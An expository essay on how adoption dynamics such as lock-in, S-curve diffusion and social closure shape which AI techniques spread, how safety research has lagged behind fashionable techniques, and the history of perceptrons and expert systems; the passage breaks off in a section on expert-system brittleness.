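# How social and economic forces decide which AI techniques become widely used, and what that means for AI safety

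## What wide use means and why AI safety depends on it

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm, through accidents, careless use or attacks, and how to prevent it. Safety researchers cannot examine every method for building AI, and many have chosen the methods that other AI researchers were already working on. In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues questioned that habit, arguing that the importance of a method's safety problems is tied more closely to how widely people use the method than to how many researchers study it. They added that wide use may depend more on sociological factors than on the technology.

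The study gives contrasting examples. Personal assistants were widely used by 2020 and raised many safety and ethical questions, yet the technology behind them was not especially prominent in AI research. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network misread them, had attracted many papers on defences, but the attacks in some of those papers could arise only in contrived situations, where the attacker had very particular goals and knowledge. The claim is a judgement backed by these examples. The study's own data, which showed safety research trailing AI fashion by about five years, are counts of mentions in research papers and press articles, so they don't measure use. The study also acknowledges that research interest and wide use may go together.

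### Technique, artefact and paradigm

"AI" can refer to several different things that can spread. A *technique* is a method for building AI systems, such as reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. An *artefact* is a kind of AI system as users encounter it, whatever technique was used to build it. For example, a classifier is an artefact that sorts inputs, such as medical scans, into categories.

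Distinguishing artefacts from techniques helps because some safety problems are specific to a particular combination of the two. People find a classifier built from a deep neural network hard to interpret, and one built from a simple decision tree much easier, though both do the same job. The distinction also helps people avoid the common mistake of assuming that a popular artefact must use a fashionable technique.

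A *paradigm* is a research community's lasting commitment to certain techniques and artefacts. Deep learning is the usual example in AI, because its community committed to neural networks with many layers well before the approach dominated the field. The word comes from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who in 1962 used it for the theories, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. Kuhn used it loosely, and Margaret Masterman later found three meanings in his writings: a metaphysical outlook, a sociological fact about a community, and a concrete construct that people work with. The definition here combines the last two.

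The economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea to engineering in 1982. In his account, engineers working within a "technological paradigm" share an idea of progress that rests on particular technical and economic trade-offs. According to the STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a summary of his work, Dosi held that economic and institutional forces directly influence which paradigm is selected and supported. He offered no mathematical model for predicting the outcome.

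### Counting the harm

A simple product shows why scale matters:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of harm per use × severity of the harm

A widely used system can do more total harm than a rarely used one that is far more dangerous per use, as two invented examples show. People consult an AI assistant a billion times a year, and once in 100,000 uses it gives bad advice that costs the user $100, for a total of 10,000 errors and $1 million of harm. A handful of ports use an AI crane controller for 10,000 lifts a year, and once in 1,000 lifts it wrecks cargo worth $10,000, for a total of ten accidents and $100,000 of harm. The crane controller does 10,000 times as much harm per use, but the assistant does ten times as much in total because people use it 100,000 times as often. Halving the assistant's error rate would save five times as much money as preventing every crane accident.

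The product is a first approximation, and it fails in some of the cases that worry safety researchers most, such as rare catastrophes. Suppose a system has run a million times without a disaster. By a standard statistical rule, we can then conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster is below about three in a million per use. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the expected harm could be anything from zero to about $3,000 per use, so we cannot use the product to rank the system. An average is also a poor guide to a loss from which nobody recovers. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that the prospect of more general AI systems, which cover many more tasks, has long raised concern about larger and more critical risks. Techniques that lead towards such systems may therefore deserve attention before many people use them.

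The word "uses" is another weakness. A program that balances a national electricity supply may have a single operator and millions of people who depend on it, so counting operators makes it look negligible. For systems like this, it makes more sense to count the people affected or the decisions made about them.

### Increasing returns: how one technology shuts out another

If use matters this much, safety researchers need some idea of what causes it. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, firm or government to use a technology, and *diffusion* is the spread of adoption through a population. Economists, marketing researchers and sociologists have each developed a general account of diffusion.

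The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how a technology can take over a whole market without being better than its rivals. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies *increasing returns*, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), gives two sources of increasing returns. Experience with a technology leads to better versions, as happened with supersonic aircraft once actual designs had flown, and a shared standard is worth more to each user when others share it.

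In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an outmoded one. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a permanent choice on arrival. Half prefer A and half prefer B, apart from any benefit of joining other users. Consider a user who prefers B by an amount d and gains s from each fellow adopter. If A leads by n users, that lead is worth sn to this user, who chooses A once n exceeds d/s. With d = 10 and s = 0.5, the threshold is a lead of 20. If A has 70 users and B has 52, the lead of 18 is worth 9, so the newcomer chooses B. If A has 73, the lead of 21 is worth 10.5, so the newcomer chooses A.

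From then on everyone takes A, including those who dislike it, and the lead can only grow. This is *lock-in*, in which increasing returns keep a technology in place even against a rival that might be better. Before that point, the lead moves like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin, up one when an A-lover arrives and down one when a B-lover does. Suppose the two groups are symmetric, and a user who finds A and B equally good sticks with their original preference. Then one technology reaches a lead of 21 after 441 arrivals on average (21 × 21), and each is equally likely to get there first. A chance lead of 7 raises A's probability of winning to two in three, because A is then 14 steps from a lead of 21 while B is 28 steps from one.

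Arthur concluded that such a market may settle on an inefficient choice, that even full knowledge of supply and demand is not enough to predict the winner, and that small early events can decide it. He also found that the result is hard to reverse, which matters most directly for safety. If B is the safer technology but A already leads by 100 users, even a person who prefers B is 40 better off with A (0.5 × 100, less 10). A subsidy of 30 for choosing B would persuade nobody, and the subsidy needed grows with every new user of A. The subsidy needed to promote a safer technique is therefore smallest early on, when people know least about which technique is safer.

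Some technologies behave differently. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. When returns diminish like this, competing technologies share the market, and early chance events have no lasting effect.

Economists also disagree about how often lock-in favours the worse option, a dispute Puffert describes in *Path Dependence*. In one of Arthur's examples, option A gives its first user a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's payoff starts at 4 and rises by 3 with every ten. B would overtake A after 30 adoptions, but nobody adopts it because each newcomer compares only the current payoffs. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that an owner of B who foresaw this would sell below cost at first and recover the money later. They had already disputed the most famous supposed case of bad lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, citing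 ergonomic studies that gave the rival Dvorak layout an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent at most.

Puffert replies that lock-in happens with unproven products in untested markets, where foresight is poorest. Foresight does not always help, because Arthur found that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. Whether a worse option gets locked in depends mainly on who knows the payoffs in time and whether anyone owns the better option. A technique that researchers have published openly has no owner to subsidise it, so it fits Arthur's assumptions fairly well. A commercial chatbot fits them less well, because the company behind it can cut prices to build a lead. Sara Hooker describes a related effect, the "hardware lottery", in which a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

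Lock-in can affect habits as well as products. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models people who hand work to AI and decide whether to check the results. Skipping the check can be in each person's interest, but when most people skip it, the standards of knowledge they all rely on decline. The argument is theoretical, but it describes a harm that multiplying the harm per use by the number of uses would miss, because the harm comes from the scale of use rather than from any single use.

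### The S-curve: how fast a technology spreads

The Bass model, from marketing research, describes how fast a technology spreads when it has no close competitor, whereas Arthur's model is about which technology wins. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, Bass (1969) assumed that when a person first buys a product depends on how many others have already bought it. The model predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well when tested against historical data for eleven consumer durables.

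In its period-by-period form the equation is:

n(t) = [p + q × N(t−1)/M] × [M − N(t−1)]

Here n(t) is the number of new adopters in period t, N(t−1) is the number who have already adopted, and M is the number who ever will. The coefficient p reflects adoption on people's own initiative, and q reflects imitation of others. The second bracket is the number of people yet to adopt.

*The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives values for a room temperature control unit of p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and M = 16 million. In the first period nobody has adopted yet, so only p counts, and 0.1 × 16 million gives 1.6 million buyers. In the second, a tenth of the market already owns the product, so the first bracket becomes 0.1 + 0.41 × 0.1 = 0.141. Multiplying that by the 14.4 million people who remain gives about 2.03 million new buyers. Sales peak in the fourth period at about 2.5 million, then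 fall as the market fills. A plot of total adopters over time steepens and then flattens, forming a stretched S.

The curve shows how much time safety researchers have before a product is widely used. With these values, if they begin at launch and need four periods to understand a flaw, 53% of the eventual users will already have the product when they publish.

The timing of adoption is hard to predict. Lilien and colleagues warn that most past data come from products that succeeded, so forecasts based on them are too optimistic about new products. The coefficients become reliable only after several periods of sales, after the firm has made its main investments. The basic model also treats the size of the market as fixed and leaves out other innovations the product may depend on.

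AI doesn't fit those assumptions well. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, argue that AI spreads unevenly, through many domains at once, and depends on data, computing power and communications that are developing at the same time. They found few quantitative models of its diffusion. In their own model, progress in one technology raises the limit on how far related technologies can grow, and too much investment can turn growth into chaotic booms and busts. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fits an S-curve to nine yearly survey figures on company use of AI, from 2017 to 2025. The curve accounted for only 70% of the variation, a weak fit for data of this sort, and the paper acknowledges that adoption did not follow a clean S-curve.

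### Closure: how groups settle what a technology is for

Both models rest on the assumption that everybody knows what the technology is. Sociologists who study the social construction of technology examine how people come to agree on that. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, argued that different social groups understand the same object differently, and that its design stays open until they stop disagreeing. *Closure* is the point at which a field treats a technical controversy as settled.

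Pinch and Bijker's main case is the bicycle. John Dunlop introduced the air tyre to cure vibration. Sporting cyclists on high-wheeled machines did not regard vibration as a problem, the public thought the tyre hideous, and most engineers considered it a monstrosity. When the tyre was fitted to a racing bicycle, the crowd laughed until the bicycle outpaced its rivals, and before long no serious racer would ride on anything else. The cyclists and the public accepted the tyre because it made bicycles faster, though nobody had persuaded them that vibration was a problem. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem.

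They contrast it with rhetorical closure, in which someone declares the problem solved. Their example is an advertisement that promised "almost absolute safety" to riders of the "Facile" bicycle, although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. On this account, a safety problem can vanish from discussion without anyone having fixed it, because closure depends on whether the relevant groups see the problem as solved.

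Similarly, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some accidents involving self-driving vehicles happened because people misunderstood what the vehicles could do. Many thought the cars of that time could drive themselves, when they were really aids to a human driver, and names such as "auto-pilot" added to the confusion. This belief changed how people drove, even though the underlying technique was the same.

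In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which AI gradually strips people of control, because they tend to extend current trends and leave out how people interpret what is happening, organise and push back. Jedlička uses historical analogies to argue that these reactions could redirect or reverse the spread of AI. This argument widens the range of plausible futures but gives little help in deciding which to prepare for.

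Klein and Kleinman (2002) point out in *The Social Construction of Technology* that the constructivist account implicitly treats all groups as equals and assumes that every relevant group takes part. It describes consensus without explaining why one group's view prevailed. Some groups have money, patents or legal authority, and others are excluded altogether. A field can therefore reach closure on an AI system while the people it harms have had no say in judging whether it works.

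## How safety research has followed the techniques in fashion

To find out whether safety researchers follow fashion, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues counted the topics of AI papers from 1970 to 2017, then compared the safety papers with the rest. They took about 111,000 documents from AI Topics, an archive maintained by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. About 11,000 came from research sources, ranging from the association's own conferences to *Nature* and *New Scientist*. Most of the others were news stories and blog posts.

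The researchers sorted the documents by keyword into 14 techniques and 10 artefacts. For instance, a document that mentioned "perceptron" counted towards neural networks. They took the techniques from earlier studies of AI keywords. For the artefacts, members of a group from several disciplines proposed lists independently and revised them until they agreed. The artefacts include the "agent", which perceives and acts in an environment, the "dialoguer", which holds a conversation, and the "extractor", which finds items in a store of knowledge, as a search engine does.

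A separate list of more than 100 keywords picked out the documents about safety. The keywords covered 22 categories of safety issue, including privacy, autonomous weapons and people's dependency on AI. They matched about 21,000 documents, of which only about 1,500 were research papers.

### The five-year lag

The researchers plotted the share of mentions that each technique and artefact received over time, once for all research papers and once for safety papers alone. The shares peaked later in the safety papers.

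| Technique or artefact | Prominent in AI research | Prominent in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | mid 1980s | early 1990s |
| Planning and scheduling | late 1990s | a few years later |
| Extractors | late 1980s | early 1990s |
| Agents | late 1990s | early 2000s |

Knowledge representation, which stores facts and rules in a form that a program can reason with, made up almost half of the mentions in AI research during the 1980s. In the safety papers of the 1990s, it reached about 60%. Extractors made up about half of the mentions in AI research in the late 1980s and more than three quarters of those in safety papers in the early 1990s.

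Hernández-Orallo and colleagues inferred a *safety lag* of roughly five years between a technique's rise in AI research or use and the rise of research on its safety. They concluded that safety researchers react to techniques that are already dominant and neglect the rest, whereas engineers in other fields more often consider safety from the start.

### How firm the figure is

The researchers judged the dates by eye from smoothed curves, and some of the gaps are small. A gap from the "late 1980s" to the "early 1990s" could be one year or six. Elsewhere in the study, they write that extractors became very popular in AI research around 1990, which leaves almost no lag. For agents, they compare a rise to prominence in AI research with a peak in safety research, but they also date the dominance of agents in AI research to 2000. That lag might also disappear if they compared peak with peak. The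 gap is clearest for knowledge representation.

The four comparisons are also not independent. Expert systems, which answer questions by applying stored rules, count as extractors, and their builders relied on knowledge representation, so two rows of the table may reflect a single wave of interest.

The safety sample is also small. Spread evenly, 1,500 papers over 48 years would be about 31 a year, or two per technique, so a few papers could move a peak. The researchers suggested that the small sample might explain why the safety curves swing more sharply. Smoothing reduces such swings but makes the date of each peak less precise. Because the curves show shares, a technique can decline on the plot while the number of papers about it grows.

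The choice of keywords may have created part of the lag. The safety list included "belief revision" because it resembles the problem of a machine-learning system encountering unfamiliar data. But belief revision is also a standard topic in logic-based AI, concerning how a reasoner should update its beliefs, and many people who wrote about it may not have been thinking about safety. If the topic flourished in the early 1990s, it alone would have produced a "safety" peak for knowledge representation. The researchers were surprised by how strongly knowledge representation was associated with the safety category in later papers, and they suggested belief revision as the reason.

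The archive's coverage is also uneven. Its media documents come mostly from the last two or three years of the period, so the researchers could not look for a lag in the press. The data stop in 2017, five years after deep learning took off, which is too early to test a five-year lag on the most important technique of the time. Other counts suggest that safety research responded to deep learning roughly three or four years after 2012. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in safety research from 2015. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found growth from 2016, which they assumed was partly due to deep learning. But both teams counted safety research of every kind, and they dated the start of a rise rather than its peak.

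Finally, the study counted mentions of techniques, not their use, so it does not show how much time a lag would leave safety researchers before a technique reaches the public. If a technique takes ten years to get from the laboratory to the market, researchers who start five years late still have five years to study it before its release, but they have none if it reaches the public within months. The study gives reasonable grounds for thinking that safety research tends to follow the techniques in fashion, but the five-year figure is too uncertain to plan around.

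### The gaps in coverage

The researchers used the same keywords to map which safety issues appeared alongside which techniques in papers from 2010 to 2018. Notably little safety work mentioned reinforcement learning. They found no link between it and safe exploration, the problem of preventing a system that learns by trial and error from doing damage during its trials. There was also little safety literature on probabilistic methods or on evolutionary methods, which improve programs by variation and selection.

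Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledged that the apparent gap in safety research on reinforcement learning may have reflected papers missing from the archive they used. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes of academic literature in November 2023 and found that safe reinforcement learning was one of the field's four main clusters. Unsafe exploration came up more often in their sample than adversarial attacks. Some of that work may have appeared after the 2020 study, so it is also possible that the gap was real and researchers later filled it.

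Conversational systems appeared slightly less often in media items that mentioned safety than in media items as a whole. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, whose data end five years before the release of ChatGPT, took this difference as a sign that journalists and the public perhaps worried less than experts about the harms of such systems.

### Whether safety research could come first

Some delay is unavoidable because researchers can't study certain problems until the system exists. *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, an overview of the field, cites "glitch tokens", rare strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" that made GPT models behave erratically. Developers train a neural network without knowing which algorithm it will learn, so they could hardly have predicted this fault from the design. Other harms emerge only after long use. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) points out that damage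 to people's thinking and mental health is hard to identify in its early stages.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that safety research has always developed in reaction to new technology, from work on the structural integrity of aircraft to work on the security of the internet. If they are right, AI is less of an exception among engineering fields than the 2020 study implied.

These points justify only part of the lag. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured it from a time when the technique was already prominent in research and people had usually been building systems with it for years. Some problems also don't depend on the details of a system. An earlier paper by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, lists properties that matter under any technique, such as whether an operator can interrupt the system and whether it can tamper with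 the source of its own rewards. Researchers can work on questions like these early, though they risk studying a version of the problem that never arises.

Safety researchers can anticipate a future harm and still assume that today's favourite technique will cause it. A reactive field is therefore compatible with more recent evidence that seems to contradict it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 AI ethics papers and described the safety work as mainly anticipatory, because it concentrates on risks from what AI systems may become able to do. Many of the safety papers came from organisations devoted to safety, where one would expect people to look ahead.

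### Conference papers from 2020 to 2025

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count of safety papers, among 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Most of the growth came after 2023, with the share rising from 1.5% that year to 4.0% in 2024. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

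Silva and Oduro classified the papers with a language model rather than by keyword, because a word like "alignment" can refer either to an AI system's values or to matching up two images. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. In a second pass, it kept only the safety and ethics papers that treated the concern as a main goal or as equal to their other goals. A different model given the same instructions matched 98% of the first-pass decisions about what to keep and 85% of the second-pass ones. Since most papers pass the second stage, much of that 85% agreement could occur by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the second pass scored 0.46.

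The mix of safety research changed as much as its size. The paper counts below follow from the published shares and yearly totals.

| Kind of safety research | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (about 8) |

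Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, fell by more than 20 percentage points as a share of papers, even though its output grew about twentyfold. The number of papers on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an idealised agent would reason and choose, barely changed while other areas multiplied, although Silva and Oduro write that it almost disappeared. They also mark the 2020 shares as unstable, since with only 34 papers that year, one more or fewer shifts a share by about three points.

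Work on attacking and constraining language models grew the most. Silva and Oduro connect this growth with the deployment of chat models, which fits the idea that safety researchers follow the techniques around them. The response seems to have taken less than five years, with the sharpest rise between one and two years after ChatGPT's release. But nobody can calculate a lag between peaks yet, because neither curve has peaked.

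Silva and Oduro argue that the field of AI safety leaves out anti-Black racism, and they report that none of the 2,182 safety papers in their sample names Black communities. They stated beforehand which results would count against their argument. They chose a narrow definition of safety, covering highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse and loss of control, because AI companies use a similar definition to decide when they must act. This definition suits their argument, but it also affects the trend, because few highly capable systems existed in 2020 and a definition built around them was bound to find few papers from that year.

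The definition of safety research strongly affects which papers count. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and then a language model to classify papers from many of the same conferences, but their broader definition includes the general robustness of machine-learning systems. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research, and their own model classified only 27% of them as safety. The two studies agreed 81% of the time on ethics papers.

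### Why the two studies do not join up

Extending the 2020 curves with the newer figures would be misleading, because the sources, definitions and sorting methods all differ. About 14% of the research papers in AI Topics counted as safety papers, averaged over the whole period to 2017, while Silva and Oduro's figure for 2020 is 0.5%. Joining the two would make safety research appear to collapse at a time when other counts show it growing quickly. Silva and Oduro also recorded the kind of safety problem but not the technique behind it, so their data cannot show whether safety work on a given technique lags behind the technique itself.

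Other counts are just as hard to combine. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis from the Emerging Technology Observatory, puts safety at only about 2% of AI research from 2018 to 2023, even under a very broad definition, because it covers far more than the leading conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched leading conferences by keyword and found that safety rose from about 9% of papers in 2022 to 12% in 2025, while generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from about 15% to 50%. Their count shows safety research growing more slowly than research on generative AI, whereas Silva and Oduro's shows it growing very fast. The counts disagree largely because some define "safety" as any work on risk and harm, and others as only work on the most capable systems.

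### Research compared with use

None of these counts measures use, and safety papers contain little evidence about it. In Silva and Oduro's sample, 94% of safety papers relied on automated scores, 0.8% drew on deployed systems, and about 1% studied people. Accident records come closer to measuring use, although their totals also depend on how many incidents people report. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI report, cites 362 incidents in a public database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

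Chalkidis and Søgaard report that more than a billion people use generative AI, yet only ten of roughly 18,000 conference papers in 2025 dealt with its effects on thinking and mental health. None of the ten covered deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising once AI does the work. Researchers already knew of the problem, since "cognitive atrophy" was on the 2020 study's list of safety issues. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies prioritise harms that break the law or put off customers, and that academics follow the companies' lead. Harms that build up over many conversations are also harder to test for than a single offensive answer. They present these explanations as their own judgement, which later research would need to check.

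## Symbolic AI and neural networks, 1958 to the 1990s

Symbolic AI and neural networks are the two oldest rival approaches in AI. In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules, and a program reasons with them. A neural network learns from examples. Suppose a post office wants a machine to read handwritten digits. A symbolic programmer might write the rule that a closed loop above a straight stem is a 9, then add more rules for people who leave the loop open. Someone building a network would show it thousands of digits labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure would adjust the numbers inside the network until its answers matched the labels. People can read the rules and argue about them, but the network's knowledge is spread across all its numbers, and no single number has to represent a loop.

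Most researchers had given up on neural networks by 1970, and many returned to them in the late 1980s. Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the participants for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, the most detailed history of the dispute over neural networks.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, built the best-known early network, the perceptron, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. The Mark 1 Perceptron filled a room and had 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and eight output units. Fixed, randomly placed wires connected the sensors to the intermediate units. Only the connections to the output units had adjustable strengths, or weights, each set by a small motor.

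An output unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and fires if the sum reaches a threshold. After each training example, the weights change by this rule:

change in weight = learning rate × (correct answer − actual answer) × input

With a learning rate of 0.5, Rosenblatt's procedure adds 0.5 to the weight of every active connection when a unit outputs 0 and the correct answer is 1. It subtracts 0.5 from those weights when the unit outputs 1 and the correct answer is 0. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights can perform a task, this procedure will find one in a finite number of steps, but the theorem does not guarantee that such a setting exists.

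The Navy and Rosenblatt announced the perceptron at a press event in Washington in July 1958. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a simulation on an IBM computer learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view, and answered correctly in 97 of 100 trials. The perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped, so it could not have told squares from triangles of similar size in random positions.

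Marshall Yovits, who oversaw the Navy's funding, told Olazaran that a government agency needed such publicity to keep public support. Rosenblatt complained about the headlines and wrote about the machine's limits. His 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train networks with several adjustable layers.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on symbolic AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent several years studying those limits and published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The usual illustration is the "exclusive or" function, XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single output unit receives the inputs directly, through weights *u* and *v*, and has threshold *t*. To compute XOR, it must meet four conditions:

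| First input | Second input | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *u* ≥ *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *v* ≥ *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *u* + *v* < *t* |

The two middle conditions make *u* + *v* at least 2*t*, which is greater than *t* because *t* is positive. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works and training cannot find one.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit has a threshold of 1.5 and input weights of 1, so it fires only when both inputs are 1. It connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and also receives both inputs directly, with weights of 1. It therefore fires when one input is active, because it receives a total of 1, but not when both are, because it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

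Researchers knew this well before 1969. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins used XOR to show the limits of single-layer networks and recommended adding layers. Minsky and Papert proved more general limits on perceptrons like Rosenblatt's, whose fixed intermediate units each receive signals from only part of the image. To decide whether the number of active sensors is odd or even, a task known as parity, at least one unit must receive signals from every sensor, however large the image. An intermediate unit in the Mark 1 could receive at most 40 connections from the 400 sensors, so the machine could never have computed parity over its whole field of view, which an ordinary program can do by counting. Minsky and Papert also showed that, as the image grows, the units need ever more connections to decide whether a figure is in one piece.

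Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several adjustable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to more layers would be sterile, but they called the question an important research problem and said that somebody might yet find a powerful learning theorem. Many people took *Perceptrons* as a verdict on neural networks in general. Minsky later joked that the book was "often cited but never read". *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023), a study of the book's mathematics, opens with that remark.

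### Why researchers left neural networks

Olazaran explains this reading of the book sociologically. The proofs were sound, but researchers disagreed about what followed from them. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so parity was a poor test for a model of human perception. He saw the single-layer machine as a first step and accused Minsky and Papert of treating it as the finished design.

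In Olazaran's account, Block's side lost because it had fewer allies. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) provided about 75% of US funding for AI in the decade from 1964, and concentrated it on a few centres devoted to symbolic AI. Those centres also had the computers. The network group at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) did not get one for simulations until 1964, four years into its main project. The Office of Naval Research could offer Rosenblatt only tens of thousands of dollars, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions. A leading collection of AI papers in 1963 left out neural networks. By the time the book appeared, the symbolic camp had enough authority to get its interpretation accepted, which ended the dispute.

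In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind the research in *Perceptrons* and that he and Minsky had thought neural networks were a waste of money. But he protested that more than half the book reported things perceptrons could do, and that researchers looking for one universal mechanism had misread it.

The rival explanation is that researchers gave up on neural networks because they could not make them work. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had its own learning rule for single-layer networks but could not extend it to several layers. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1966, the group had moved to adaptive antennas. The SRI group failed at the same problem and switched to a symbolic robotics project. In Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, Nils Nilsson,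 who was in the SRI group, gives this failure as the main reason for the decline of neural network research.

Hardware was also a problem. Rosenblatt called the Mark 1's motor-driven weights an "intolerable" solution for very large systems. Yovits thought a bigger machine would have been pointless with the components of the time.

The dates support the technical explanation. Two of the three main groups had left at least three years before the book came out, so its publication cannot have driven them away. Citation counts in *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) show symbolic work gaining on neural networks from the early 1960s. Widrow's choice is especially informative because he kept the learning rule and changed only its application. He would probably have dropped the rule too if hostility to the technique had been the main cause.

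However, Minsky had been publishing his criticisms since 1961, had consulted for SRI, and had taught the researcher whom SRI hired to lead its move into symbolic programming. Olazaran argues that these criticisms had weakened the field long before the book appeared. The participants were also recalling events more than twenty years later, when networks were back in favour and nobody wanted to be seen as having abandoned them out of deference.

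Rosenblatt's case is harder to assign to either side. He kept working on perceptrons until his death in 1971, but with little money. A Navy official said Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book, partly because he did not promise practical applications. A Cornell colleague blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a law of about 1970 that required military research to serve a military need.

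Later events support Olazaran's account. Paul Werbos worked out the core of a method for training several layers in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, but it attracted little attention for about a decade. The number of weights was not an absolute barrier either. SRI's machine of the 1960s had 6,600 adjustable weights, and a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained to read postcodes in 1989 had just under 10,000, although training it took days on a computer far faster than any of the 1960s. The lack of a training method best explains why the leading groups left, but Olazaran's account better explains why so few people kept looking for one and why a proof about one kind of neural network discredited all kinds.

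### Expert systems in use

Symbolic AI reached business mainly through expert systems, programs that applied rules obtained from human specialists. A well-documented example is XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital sold computers in many combinations of parts, and its staff had to check that each order included the right cables, cabinets and power supplies. Under a typical rule, roughly, if a cabinet held a component and had space for a power supply but lacked one, XCON added a supply of the right voltage to the order.

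Digital began using XCON in 1980. In 1989 two of its employees, Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor, put the net return from XCON and related systems at more than $40 million a year. This was the company's own estimate, but it helps explain why other firms wanted expert systems. Configuring computers suited expert systems unusually well, because the parts were known, the constraints were explicit, and technicians could spot a mistake when they assembled the machine.

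Governments added to the demand. Japan began its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers designed for logical reasoning. The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on military AI and the hardware for it. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the 1970s as years of steady growth for AI research and the 1980s boom as a government-funded bubble.

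Start-ups sold the tools. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) studies start-ups including Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which made computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI. *AI memories*, written by someone who worked with AI vendors in the 1980s, says the expert systems business never grew very large but attracted undue attention.

Some researchers expected trouble. *A History of AI* recounts that at the field's leading conference in 1984, Drew McDermott asked a panel audience to imagine that the big strategic projects and all the start-ups had failed within five years. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, after cheaper general-purpose workstations became able to run the same programs. The Strategic Computing Initiative cut off new AI spending the following year, and firms abandoned many expert systems in the 1990s. In *Implications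 for AI Research*, Senator points out that commercial hopes drive such booms, but the busts that follow reduce research funding as well as investment.

### Brittleness, verification and liability

Expert systems could give good advice within the range their rules covered and absurd advice just outside it, a fault known as brittleness. In 1984 John McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI, gave the example of Mycin, a program that recommended antibiotics. For a case of cholera, Mycin would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but untreated dehydration would kill the patient first. Mycin's rules covered infections but not the possibility that a patient could die during treatment. A doctor would probably have noticed the omission, so the danger was greater for users who turned to the program because they lacked that expertise.

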